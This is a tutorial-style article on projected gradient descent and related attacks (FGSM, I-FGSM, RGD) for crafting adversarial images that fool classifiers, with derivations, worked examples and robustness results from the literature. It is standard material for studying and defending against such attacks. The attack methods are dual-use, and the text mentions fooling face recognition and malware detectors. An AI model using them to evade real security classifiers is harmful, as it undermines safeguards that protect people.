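# Projected gradient descent as an adversarial attack: how the method of search shapes the adversarial examples found

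## Adversarial examples and the terms needed to compare attacks

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its true label has not changed. The input is usually a photograph. For example, an attacker might alter the pixels of a picture of a dog by amounts too small to notice, so that an image classifier that had recognised the dog now labels it an ostrich. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard method for finding such alterations. It repeatedly takes small steps that increase the classifier's error, and after each step it brings the picture back within a fixed limit on how far it may differ from the original.

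Researchers showed as early as 2004 that doctored messages could fool linear spam filters, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that deep neural networks could also be fooled. It made almost imperceptible changes to photographs that AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, had classified correctly, until the network labelled them "ostrich". *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first published in 2013, independently used gradients to disguise malicious PDF files as harmless ones. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, describes the two papers as concurrent work and recalls coining the term "adversarial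 examples" while helping to write the Szegedy paper.

Adversarial changes reduce a classifier's accuracy far more than random noise of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with about a sixteenth of that standard deviation brought accuracy down to zero. Since random changes are unlikely to produce an adversarial example, an attacker has to search for one and needs a direction to search in.

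### Loss and the two gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of brightness values and turns them into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, z. A function named softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. Suppose the logits for a picture are 2 for dog, 1 for wolf and 0 for ostrich. The probabilities are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the answer is dog.

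A loss function measures how wrong the model's output is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If the picture shows a dog, the loss is −log 0.67, or about 0.41. If it shows an ostrich, the loss is about 2.41. An attacker wants a wrong label, but the label is a poor guide for a search because it stays the same across large regions of inputs and then changes abruptly. The loss changes smoothly, so attackers try to increase it and hope that the label changes as a result.

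The loss L(θ, x, y) depends on the model's weights θ, the input x and the label y. Training computes how fast the loss would change as each weight changes, with the images and labels held fixed. These rates form the gradient with respect to the weights, and training moves the weights against it to reduce the loss. An attack holds the weights fixed and computes the same kind of rate for each pixel value. For an image made of 3,072 numbers, the gradient with respect to the input (the input gradient) is a list of 3,072 rates. Where a rate is positive, slightly increasing that pixel value raises the loss. Backpropagation computes both gradients, which is why, as the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out, the property that makes networks trainable also makes them easy to attack.

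In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs, to explain why invisible changes can matter. Suppose the average size of a weight is m, and the attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in whichever direction raises the score. The effects add up, and the score rises by ε·m·n. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, that is about 96m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically shift the score by only about 1.7m if the weights are all of similar size. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough over short distances for the same arithmetic to apply.

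### What counts as a small change

Take an input x that the classifier C labels correctly as y. Adding a perturbation δ produces an adversarial example if

C(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation under some chosen norm, and ε is the attacker's budget. All the perturbations within the budget make up the norm ball. The pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, or the result is not an image.

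Papers on adversarial examples mostly use two norms to measure the size of a change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Image files commonly store each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest step is 1/255 of the full range. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has three such values per pixel, or 3,072 in all. Under the L∞ norm, a budget of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change all of these values at once, each independently by up to 8 steps, so a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108.

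Changing all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1.74 could make that change, and could also switch three values from fully off to fully on and leave the rest unchanged, which the L∞ budget forbids. Interpreting a value of ε therefore requires knowing which norm it uses.

The formal definition deliberately leaves out any check that the true label of x + δ is still y. Researchers assume it is because the change is small. Goodfellow calls this set-up a "toy game", useful for basic research because labels can easily be copied from known images to nearby unlabelled points. How reliable the copied labels are depends on the norm. In Goodfellow's comparison of MNIST digits, a real 4 and a real 9 were only 2.83 apart in L2 distance, while random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moved a 4 by 4.8 and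 left it a 4. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that no such distance perfectly measures what people see as similar.

Researchers don't agree on a definition of "adversarial example". Goodfellow now prefers a broader one that covers any input designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it is a small perturbation of another input. The narrower definition, which requires a small perturbation, is more practical for comparing attacks because two attacks can search exactly the same ball around an input, and any difference in what they find must then come from the search.

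### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute the input gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to send it inputs and see the outputs. Such an attacker can use a transfer attack. They train or borrow another model, called the surrogate, run a white-box attack on it, and submit the results to the target. Biggio and colleagues tried this on their PDF detectors with a surrogate trained on only 100 files, a fifth as many as were used to train the target. The disguised files evaded the target only slightly less often than when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

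Adversarial examples do not always transfer this well. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples on one small digit classifier and tried them on a wider network of the same design, where they caused errors 6.6% of the time. Examples made on the wider network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, with perturbations of nearly the same average size. Both sets fooled the models they were made on every time. A transfer rate therefore applies only to a particular set of examples, source model and target model.

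Attacks also differ in the kind of mistake they are meant to cause. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, and usually works by raising the loss on the true label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts a particular wrong class, and works by lowering the loss on that label. Goodfellow gives the example of someone trying to get past a face-recognition system into a secure building, who needs to be mistaken for a person with access, not a random stranger. The target class can be chosen in different ways, and Carlini and Wagner report separate results for a randomly chosen wrong class, the easiest one to reach and the hardest.

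### Training against the attack

PGD has a second use, as part of a defence. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated as the training goes along. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a single min-max problem:

minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

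In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the defender looks for weights that keep this worst loss low on average (the E) over the data. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) describe the training loop. Each iteration draws a new batch of images, searches for the worst perturbation of each image under the current weights, and updates the weights as if the perturbed images were the training data.

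Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used PGD as the inner search to train an MNIST model that kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, the figure was 46%. These figures are robust accuracies, meaning the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. They are best read as upper bounds, because a better attack might find adversarial examples the earlier one missed. Vassilev and colleagues count adversarial training among the most promising defences, though it reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs.

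The formula requires the true maximum, but no practical attack is guaranteed to find it, so the model trains on whatever the inner search returns.

### The data manifold

The space of all possible 32×32 colour images has 3,072 dimensions. An image with randomly chosen pixel values almost always looks like static, and photographs of real things occupy a very thin part of the space. Many researchers assume that these photographs lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, called the data manifold. A curled sheet of paper in a room is a similar case, since it is a two-dimensional surface that fills almost none of the three-dimensional space.

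An on-manifold change stays on the surface, as when the dog turns its head, the light dims, or the fur gets darker. An off-manifold change leaves the surface, such as a faint pattern over the dog that no camera would have recorded. Both kinds of change can alter the pixel values by the same small amount. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) presents evidence that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, and that others stay on it. Because the true manifold is unknown, researchers have to approximate it from data, and classifying an example as on- or off-manifold is only as reliable as that approximation.

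### Many examples around one input

A norm ball in 3,072 dimensions can contain many adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues took individual images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points in the ball around it. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball would be, and their directions from the image were nearly at right angles, yet their final losses were almost the same. Judged by loss alone, these end points are interchangeable, but the loss doesn't show whether they are alike in other respects.

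A 2013 experiment hinted that the way an attack searches affects the adversarial examples it finds. Biggio and colleagues attacked a classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s, running the search twice from the same image of a 3. When the search only lowered the classifier's score for "3", the classifier soon mislabelled the image, but the image did not look like a 7. They then added a term to the objective that rewarded closeness to known 7s. The score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a blend of the two digits. The classifier, starting image and limit on total change were the same in both searches, so the difference in the results came from the objective.

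A study of adversarial examples therefore covers only the ones its attack returned. How far its findings hold for others depends on which parts of the search led to those examples and on which property is being compared. The properties to compare are transfer, position relative to the data manifold, and learnable content. Researchers test for learnable content by labelling the altered images with the wrong class that the attack produced, training a new model on them and testing it on ordinary images. If the model does better than chance when the original contents of the images could not have helped, the perturbations must have contained patterns that predict real classes, known as non-robust features.

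The definitions don't require these properties to occur together. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) find that the first two often do, at least when transfer means fooling copies of the same network trained from different random initial weights. They separate adversarial examples that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a quirk of one trained model, though they expect a continuous spectrum between them. Whether an example lies on the manifold is a separate question. A faint texture might fool many models and help a new one learn to recognize dogs, even though no photograph of a dog contains it. A natural-looking picture might fool only one model, because that model's decision boundary is misplaced in that region.

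## How PGD searches a norm ball, step by step

PGD can start at the original image or at a random point close to it. In pseudocode, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the search runs as follows:

```
given: image x, true label y, weights θ, budget ε, step size α, number of steps T

δ ← 0, or a random point in the ball
repeat T times:
    g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the image
    δ ← δ + α · direction(g)
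    δ ← nearest point to δ in the ball ‖δ‖ ≤ ε        (projection)
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x                          (valid pixels)
return x + δ
```

Each step computes a new gradient at x + δ, the current point in the search. The slope of a deep network's loss varies between points, so the gradient at the original image soon stops matching the slope at the current point. Each new gradient requires one forward and one backward pass through the model, so a 40-step attack takes about 40 times as much computation as a one-step attack.

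Projection moves a point outside a set to the nearest point in the set, measured in a straight line, and leaves a point inside the set unchanged. For the L∞ ball, the attack clips each entry of δ separately, so anything above ε becomes ε and anything below −ε becomes −ε. For the L2 ball, if δ is longer than ε, the attack multiplies every entry by ε/‖δ‖₂, which keeps the direction and cuts the length to ε. Both rules take one line of code, but for less convenient shapes, finding the nearest point can itself require a search.

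The limit on pixel values matters most for very dark and very bright pixels. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) put both limits into one formula, with brightness on the 0–255 scale. A pixel value that started at X and has moved to X′ becomes

min{255, X + ε, max{0, X − ε, X′}}.

With ε = 8, a pixel value that starts at 3 can end up anywhere from 0 to 11. Under the L∞ norm, clipping to both ε and the pixel range gives the nearest allowed image, because both limits apply to each value separately. Under the L2 norm, rescaling and then clipping always gives an allowed image, but not always the nearest one. Some code doesn't clip to the pixel range. For example, the short PGD function in the online tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* only keeps δ within the L∞ ball, so it can push a black pixel's value below 0.

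The attack is called "descent" even though it increases the loss L. Optimisation problems are conventionally framed as minimisation, and gradient descent lowers a function by moving against its gradient. Raising L is the same as lowering −L, so Mądry and colleagues describe the attack as projected gradient descent "on the negative loss function".

### The steepest step under each norm

The pseudocode leaves direction(g) open, because the best direction depends on the norm. Over a short distance the loss is roughly linear:

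L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ, where g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The lecture notes by Mądry and colleagues define the PGD step as the steepest step of size α, meaning the δ that maximizes g·δ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ α, where g is the gradient.

Under the L∞ norm, each entry of δ can be anything from −α to α, whatever the other entries are. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and is as big as possible. Doing this for every entry gives

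δ = α·sign(g), which raises the linear estimate by α‖g‖₁.

Here sign(g) replaces each positive entry of g with 1 and each negative entry with −1, and ‖g‖₁ (the L1 norm) is the sum of the sizes of the entries. The full L∞ update is therefore

δ ← clip(δ + α·sign(g), −ε, ε).

Under the L2 norm the entries share one budget, since a large change to one pixel leaves less for the others. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that g·δ is never more than ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, and that the two are equal only when δ points the same way as g. The steepest step is then

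δ = α·g/‖g‖₂, which raises the estimate by α‖g‖₂.

Dividing the gradient g by ‖g‖₂ gives every step the same length, however steep the loss is. If δ is then longer than ε, the projection scales it back to length ε.

The steepest step isn't always a good one under a third norm, L1, which limits the total size of all the changes. The steepest L1 step changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient, which is slow for an image with thousands of values. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) found that an attack changing many values per step did far better on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than PGD with the steepest L1 step. The single-value step can also get stuck. If the chosen pixel is already fully black and the step would darken it further, clipping undoes the step and the next pass tries it again. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation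 Models* (2019) avoids this loop by choosing only pixel values that still have room to move. *Mind the box* (2021) includes the pixel limits when deriving the steepest L1 step. The step then spreads over several values, because once one of them reaches its limit, the rest of the change has to go to others.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a model has two inputs and one logit, 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.8. It predicts class A when the logit is positive and class B when it is negative. At x = (0.5, 0.4) the logit is 1.5 − 0.4 − 0.8 = 0.3, so the model correctly predicts A. To raise the loss, the attacker has to lower the logit. The model is linear, so the gradient of the loss points along (−3, 1) everywhere. The budget is ε = 0.1 and the step size is 0.04 under both norms.

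| | L∞ point | L∞ logit | L2 point | L2 logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.40) | 0.30 | (0.500, 0.400) | 0.300 |
| Step 1 | (0.46, 0.44) | 0.14 | (0.462, 0.413) | 0.174 |
| Step 2 | (0.42, 0.48) | −0.02 | (0.424, 0.425) | 0.047 |
| Step 3, projected | (0.40, 0.50) | −0.10 | (0.405, 0.432) | −0.016 |

The sign of (−3, 1) is (−1, 1), so the L∞ attack moves both inputs by 0.04 at each step. The third step would reach (0.38, 0.52), 0.02 too far in both inputs, so clipping moves the point back to the corner of the ball at (0.40, 0.50). Further steps would end at the same corner. The L2 attack moves three times as far in x₁ as in x₂. After three steps its perturbation is 0.12 long, and rescaling shortens it to 0.1, giving about (−0.095, 0.032).

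Part of the gap between −0.10 and −0.016 comes from the size of the balls, since the L∞ corner is 0.14 from the start in a straight line, while the L2 attacker can move only 0.1. Direction also matters, because the best direction for each ball is worse in the other. If the L2 attacker moved both inputs equally, the logit would only fall to 0.017, and the model would still be right. If the L∞ attacker followed the gradient until x₁ reached its limit, the logit would fall to −0.033 instead of −0.10.

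The two directions here are about 27 degrees apart. In an image with 3,072 pixel values, they would be about 37 degrees apart if the entries of the gradient followed a bell curve, and further apart if a few entries were much larger than the rest. Two PGD attacks on the same model with the same loss can therefore return quite different perturbations just because one uses the L∞ norm and the other uses L2.

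### FGSM, the one-step case

The sign step is older than PGD. Szegedy and colleagues had found their adversarial examples with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method that was too slow to run inside a training loop. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted something cheaper. They treated the loss as linear around the input and solved for the best L∞ perturbation directly, which gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

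x_adv = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)),

where ∇ₓL is the input gradient. This is PGD with a single step of size α = ε from the original image. No projection onto the ball is necessary, because the step ends exactly at one of its corners. The one-step L2 attack also has a name, "Fast Gradient L2", which appears in the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

In a linear model with weights w, one sign step in the direction that raises the score changes it by

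w·(ε·sign(w)) = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

With n weights of average magnitude m, the largest possible change in the logit, ε‖w‖₁, equals the ε·m·n from the earlier calculation. In the two-dimensional example, the weights are 3 and −1, so ‖w‖₁ is 4 and the largest possible change is 0.4. FGSM moves the logit from 0.3 to −0.1 in one step and reaches the same corner that PGD reached in three. Under an L2 limit, the largest change is ε‖w‖₂, or ε·m·√n for weights of equal magnitude. For a fixed ε, adding pixels therefore helps an L∞ attacker much more than an L2 attacker.

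FGSM is exact for logistic regression, which turns a single linear score into a probability for one of two classes. The worst-case loss has a simple formula. If the true label y is 1 or −1 and the score is w·x + b, it is

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))),

and the inner maximum of the min-max problem needs no search at all. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on FGSM digits with ε = 0.25. The perturbation was the best one possible, yet people looking at it could not readily see what it had to do with 3s or 7s.

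The attack also worked on nonlinear networks. At ε = 0.1, it made a convolutional network misclassify about 87% of a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, with an average probability of 96.6% on the wrong labels. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence for their linear explanation of adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind it more directly. A network built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, is made up of many linear pieces. If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its FGSM version would lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than paths in random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption. That seems right for the strict version of the claim, though FGSM can still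 work if the slope changes only a little from one piece to the next. For it to work, most entries of the gradient must keep their sign along the path.

### Aiming for a chosen class

For a targeted attack, the L∞ update uses the wanted label t in place of y and subtracts the step instead of adding it:

δ ← clip(δ − α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, t)), −ε, ε).

The starting point, the projection and the pixel limits stay the same. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) writes both versions as one rule with a ± sign.

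With only two classes the two versions do the same thing, since moving away from A means moving towards B. With more classes they can pull in different directions. For cross-entropy, the gradient is a weighted mixture of the gradients of the logits. Take the earlier picture of a dog, with probabilities of 0.67 for dog, 0.24 for wolf and 0.09 for ostrich. An untargeted attack follows

−0.33∇z_dog + 0.24∇z_wolf + 0.09∇z_ostrich,

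so it lowers the dog score and mostly raises the wolf score, because wolf is already the runner-up. An attack aimed at ostrich follows

−0.67∇z_dog − 0.24∇z_wolf + 0.91∇z_ostrich,

which pushes the wolf score down.

Kurakin and colleagues saw this difference on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them closely related. Their untargeted attacks tended to produce uninteresting mistakes, such as labelling one breed of sled dog as another. They therefore targeted the class to which the model gave the lowest probability for each image, and got mistakes like labelling a dog as an airplane.

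### From one step to many

The same 2016 paper introduced the iterative version of FGSM under the name "basic iterative method", though later papers mostly call it I-FGSM. It starts at the original image, and at every step it changes each pixel value by 1 out of 255 and then clips the result. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, so a budget of 8 meant 10 steps. Kurakin and colleagues chose this rule by judgement, to let the search reach the edge of the ball without too much computation.

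A companion paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), allows a fairly clean comparison of one-step and many-step attacks. In the results below, both attacks aim for the least likely class in the same L∞ ball. The figures are the share of ImageNet validation images that an Inception v3 classifier still got right, and budgets are on the 0–255 scale. Without an attack, the share was 77–78%.

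| Training | Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One step | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Ordinary | Iterative | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| On one-step examples | One step | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| On one-step examples | Iterative | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

A larger ε hardly helped the one-step attack. This attack always changes every pixel value by the full ε, so increasing ε only moves the image further in a direction computed at the start. The iterative attack updated its direction along the way and benefited from the larger ε. In the first paper, untargeted FGSM did bring accuracy close to zero at ε = 128, but that much noise also made the images unrecognisable to people.

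The lower half of the table shows that training on one-step examples made the model almost as accurate on new one-step examples as on clean images, but barely helped against the iterative attack. Kurakin and colleagues also found that models trained on FGSM examples could become more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, and they believe the model learned to infer the label from the simple, predictable pattern the step leaves. They call this effect "label leaking". It disappeared when they used an iterative attack, presumably because the resulting examples were more varied. Training on iterative examples did not make their models more robust.

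Mądry and colleagues succeeded with iterative training a year later, on the smaller MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets. They credit the multi-step update rule to Kurakin and colleagues. They added the min-max problem that the attack is meant to solve, a random starting point, and experiments suggesting that the search solves the inner problem well enough to train on. On MNIST they took 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10 they trained with 7 steps of size 2 and ε = 8, on the 0–255 scale. The trained CIFAR-10 model classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The accuracy gap between one-step and multi-step attacks is much narrower here than in the ImageNet results. Mądry and colleagues observe that for small budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD.

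Papers differ slightly in what they call "PGD". Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, reserve the name for the version with a random start, and set the I-FGSM step to ε/T so that T steps cannot leave the ball. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use "PGD" for both kinds of start, and Mądry's lecture notes start at the original image. Comparing two "PGD" results therefore requires checking where each search began. The update has changed very little. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same sign step and projection against models that answer questions about pictures, changing the image while keeping the text of the question fixed.

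### What the sign discards

Textbook projected gradient descent steps along the gradient itself, but the L∞ attack keeps only the signs, so a pixel value with a gradient of 0.001 moves as far as one with a gradient of 10. In a linear model, the signs are enough to identify the best perturbation, which is a corner of the ball. In a deep network, the signs may not be enough, because the best value for some pixels may lie inside their allowed range, and a tiny gradient may change sign after the next step.

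According to Mądry and colleagues, a practical reason to use the sign is that it makes the step size easier to choose. In *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023), Yang, Chen and colleagues searched step sizes from 0.2ε to 2ε for sign steps, but had to search from 1 to more than 10,000 for raw gradients, which are very small numbers.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the sign is necessary. They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with seven steps and ε = 8/255. Sign steps left the model with 43.19% accuracy and raw-gradient steps with 44.54%, so the raw gradient made a weaker attack even though it carries more information. Sign steps pushed 86.9% of the pixel values to the edge of their range, compared with 59.1% for raw steps, which left many values stuck near their starting point. Yang and colleagues attributed this partly to clipping. If one pixel value overshoots its limit by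 a little and another by a lot, clipping puts both at the limit, and the difference between them is lost.

Raw gradient descent (RGD), an alternative to PGD, keeps an unclipped version of the perturbation that can grow beyond the ball. At each step it clips a copy, computes the gradient there, and adds the raw gradient to the unclipped version. A pixel value that has gone far past its limit then stays at the edge until enough gradient in the other direction has accumulated to bring it back. RGD cut accuracy to 42.88% with fewer values at the edge (70.6%), so reaching the edge isn't what makes an attack strong.

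The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that RGD "consistently outperforms PGD across various settings", but the advantage is small. Across 19 combinations of model, dataset and budget, RGD lowered robust accuracy by between 0 and 1.15 percentage points more than PGD, and in 16 of them by less than half a point. Using only the gradient's sign, as PGD does, therefore makes little difference to measured robustness. Robust accuracy doesn't measure how similar the two sets of examples are, though, and the different shares of pixel values at the edge suggest that they differ.

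Tao and colleagues look at the sign in another way. Dividing a number by its own size leaves only its sign, so

sign(gᵢ) = gᵢ / √(gᵢ²).

A sign step is therefore an ordinary gradient step in which every pixel value has its own step size, set by the current gradient alone. AdaGrad, an established method for training models, also uses earlier gradients by replacing gᵢ² in the formula with the average of all the squared gradients so far. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is 4 at the first step and 0.1 at the second. The sign method moves the pixel value by a full step both times. At the second step, AdaGrad divides 0.1 by √((16 + 0.01)/2), or about 2.83, so it moves the pixel value by only 0.035 of a full step. AdaGrad also shrinks its steps further as the search goes on.

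Tao and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet images, using ten steps, ε = 8/255 and ResNet-34 as the surrogate. AdaGrad fooled ResNet-34 99.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% for I-FGSM and 98.7% for PGD with a random start. AdaGrad's images also fooled another network, DenseNet-121, 28.4% of the time, compared with 24.9% for I-FGSM's and 20.6% for PGD's. On Inception v3, the three success rates were within one percentage point of each other. AdaGrad scored slightly worse than both other methods on the paper's measure of how much the images differ from the originals, although the paper presents AdaGrad's images as at least as hard to notice as PGD's.

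The theoretical case for adaptive steps is that sign steps of a fixed size may never settle. If the best change for a pixel value is 0.05 and the step is 0.04, the search goes from 0 to 0.04, then alternates between 0.08 and 0.04. The proofs that adaptive methods converge assume that the loss is concave, or shaped like a single hill. Tao and colleagues argue that this is a fair assumption inside a small ball, but Mądry and colleagues found evidence against it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Along straight lines between the end points of different PGD runs in the same ball, the loss was highest at the ends and dipped in the middle.

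## Random starts, loss functions and step sizes

The loss surface inside a norm ball has many peaks, and PGD climbs whichever one lies uphill from its starting point. A run could therefore stop on a low peak and miss a much higher one, which would make the measured robust accuracy too high. Mądry and colleagues tested how serious this problem is by restarting PGD many times on the same image.

### Many peaks of nearly the same height

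In a first test, they ran PGD 20 times per image, each time from a random point in the L∞ ball. The loss rose similarly in every run and levelled off after a few steps. In the larger test described earlier, with 100,000 starts per image, the final losses for each image fell in a narrow band with no outliers. This was true of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although the losses were much lower for the adversarially trained ones.

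The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball. For CIFAR-10 images with ε = 8/255, that works out to an L2 distance of about 1.4. The angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. If two perturbations both change every pixel value by the full ε, a right angle means they move half of the values in the same direction and half in opposite directions, as two random patterns would. Some perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so a one-step attack could not have found them.

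Mądry and colleagues found that even where the loss dips between two end points, it stays well above the loss at a random point in the ball. High-loss regions therefore seem broad, which would help explain why nearly every start leads to one.

Mądry and colleagues concluded that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary. A first-order attack uses only the gradient of the loss to decide where to move. They argued that if 100,000 runs all end at about the same loss, other first-order attacks are unlikely to do much better, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all of them. They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time can break it. They conceded that the loss could have a few isolated peaks that are much higher. The restarts only show that gradient methods rarely find such peaks, and 100,000 points are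 a tiny sample of a ball with 784 or 3,072 dimensions.

Restarts still change the measured accuracy. The adversarially trained MNIST model kept 93.2% accuracy against one 40-step run per image, 90.4% against 20 random starts per image, and 89.3% against 20 starts of 100 steps each. For nearly 3% of the test images, the single 40-step run missed an adversarial example that another start found. If an image is only just vulnerable, two runs can end at points with almost the same loss but on opposite sides of the decision boundary.

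Two researchers who run the same PGD code with different random seeds can report the same success rate but get almost unrelated perturbations of the same image, because adversarial examples with equal loss need not be alike.

### When the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

On some networks PGD fails badly, however many starts it gets. Croce and Hein traced many of these failures to the cross-entropy loss. In terms of the logits, the loss for the true class y is

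CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The derivative of the last term with respect to any logit zᵢ is exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is just the probability pᵢ. The input gradient is therefore

∇CE = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, with the sum over the wrong classes.

As the model's confidence in the right answer increases, p_y approaches 1 and the other probabilities approach 0. Every weight in the formula then shrinks towards zero, and the gradient shrinks with them.

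Multiplying all the logits by a constant greater than 1 makes a model more certain without changing any of its answers. The earlier picture of a dog had logits of 2 for dog, 1 for wolf and 0 for ostrich, which gave the three gradients weights of −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the logits by 20 gives 40, 20 and 0, and lowers the probability of wolf to about two in a billion. Neural networks usually run in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, so the probability of dog rounds to exactly 1 and the term that lowers the dog score disappears. With a factor of 200, the probability of wolf is too small for single precision to represent, and the whole gradient becomes zero.

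The L∞ attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient would do little harm in exact arithmetic. But in floating-point arithmetic a tiny gradient can round to zero, and the sign of zero is zero, so the pixel values don't change.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD achieved very little. Croce and Hein then divided the logits by constants of up to 1,000. This restored the gradient without changing any predictions, and the same attack succeeded on many more images.

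### Losses built from differences between logits

An attacker could rescale the logits of every model before attacking it, but would have to find a suitable factor each time. Another solution is to leave out the softmax and compare the logits directly. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss does this:

CW = (largest wrong logit) − z_y.

The margin loss is positive when the model is wrong and negative when it is right. Its gradient is ∇zⱼ − ∇z_y, where j is the strongest wrong class, so the weights on the two logit gradients are always 1 and −1, however certain the model is. The loss still scales with the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that a defender could in principle use an extreme scale to interfere with attacks that use this loss too.

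They therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by a constant multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same. Adding a constant to every logit changes nothing either. For a correctly classified image, DLR lies between −1 and 0. It rises when the runner-up gets closer to the true class and also when the third class falls further behind, so the search tends to concentrate on one rival.

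For the dog picture, the three losses respond to a change of scale as follows.

| Loss | Logits 2, 1, 0 | Logits 400, 200, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.41 | 0 |
| CW | −1 | −200 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The targeted version of DLR replaces the largest wrong logit with the logit of the target class, z_t. It also replaces z₍₃₎ with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits. Without that second change, the loss would stay at −1 whenever the target was in third place, so its gradient would be zero.

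Changing the loss makes little difference on a network whose cross-entropy gradient already works well. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model had 46.8% accuracy under 30 steps of PGD with the CW loss and 45.8% under 20 steps with cross-entropy.

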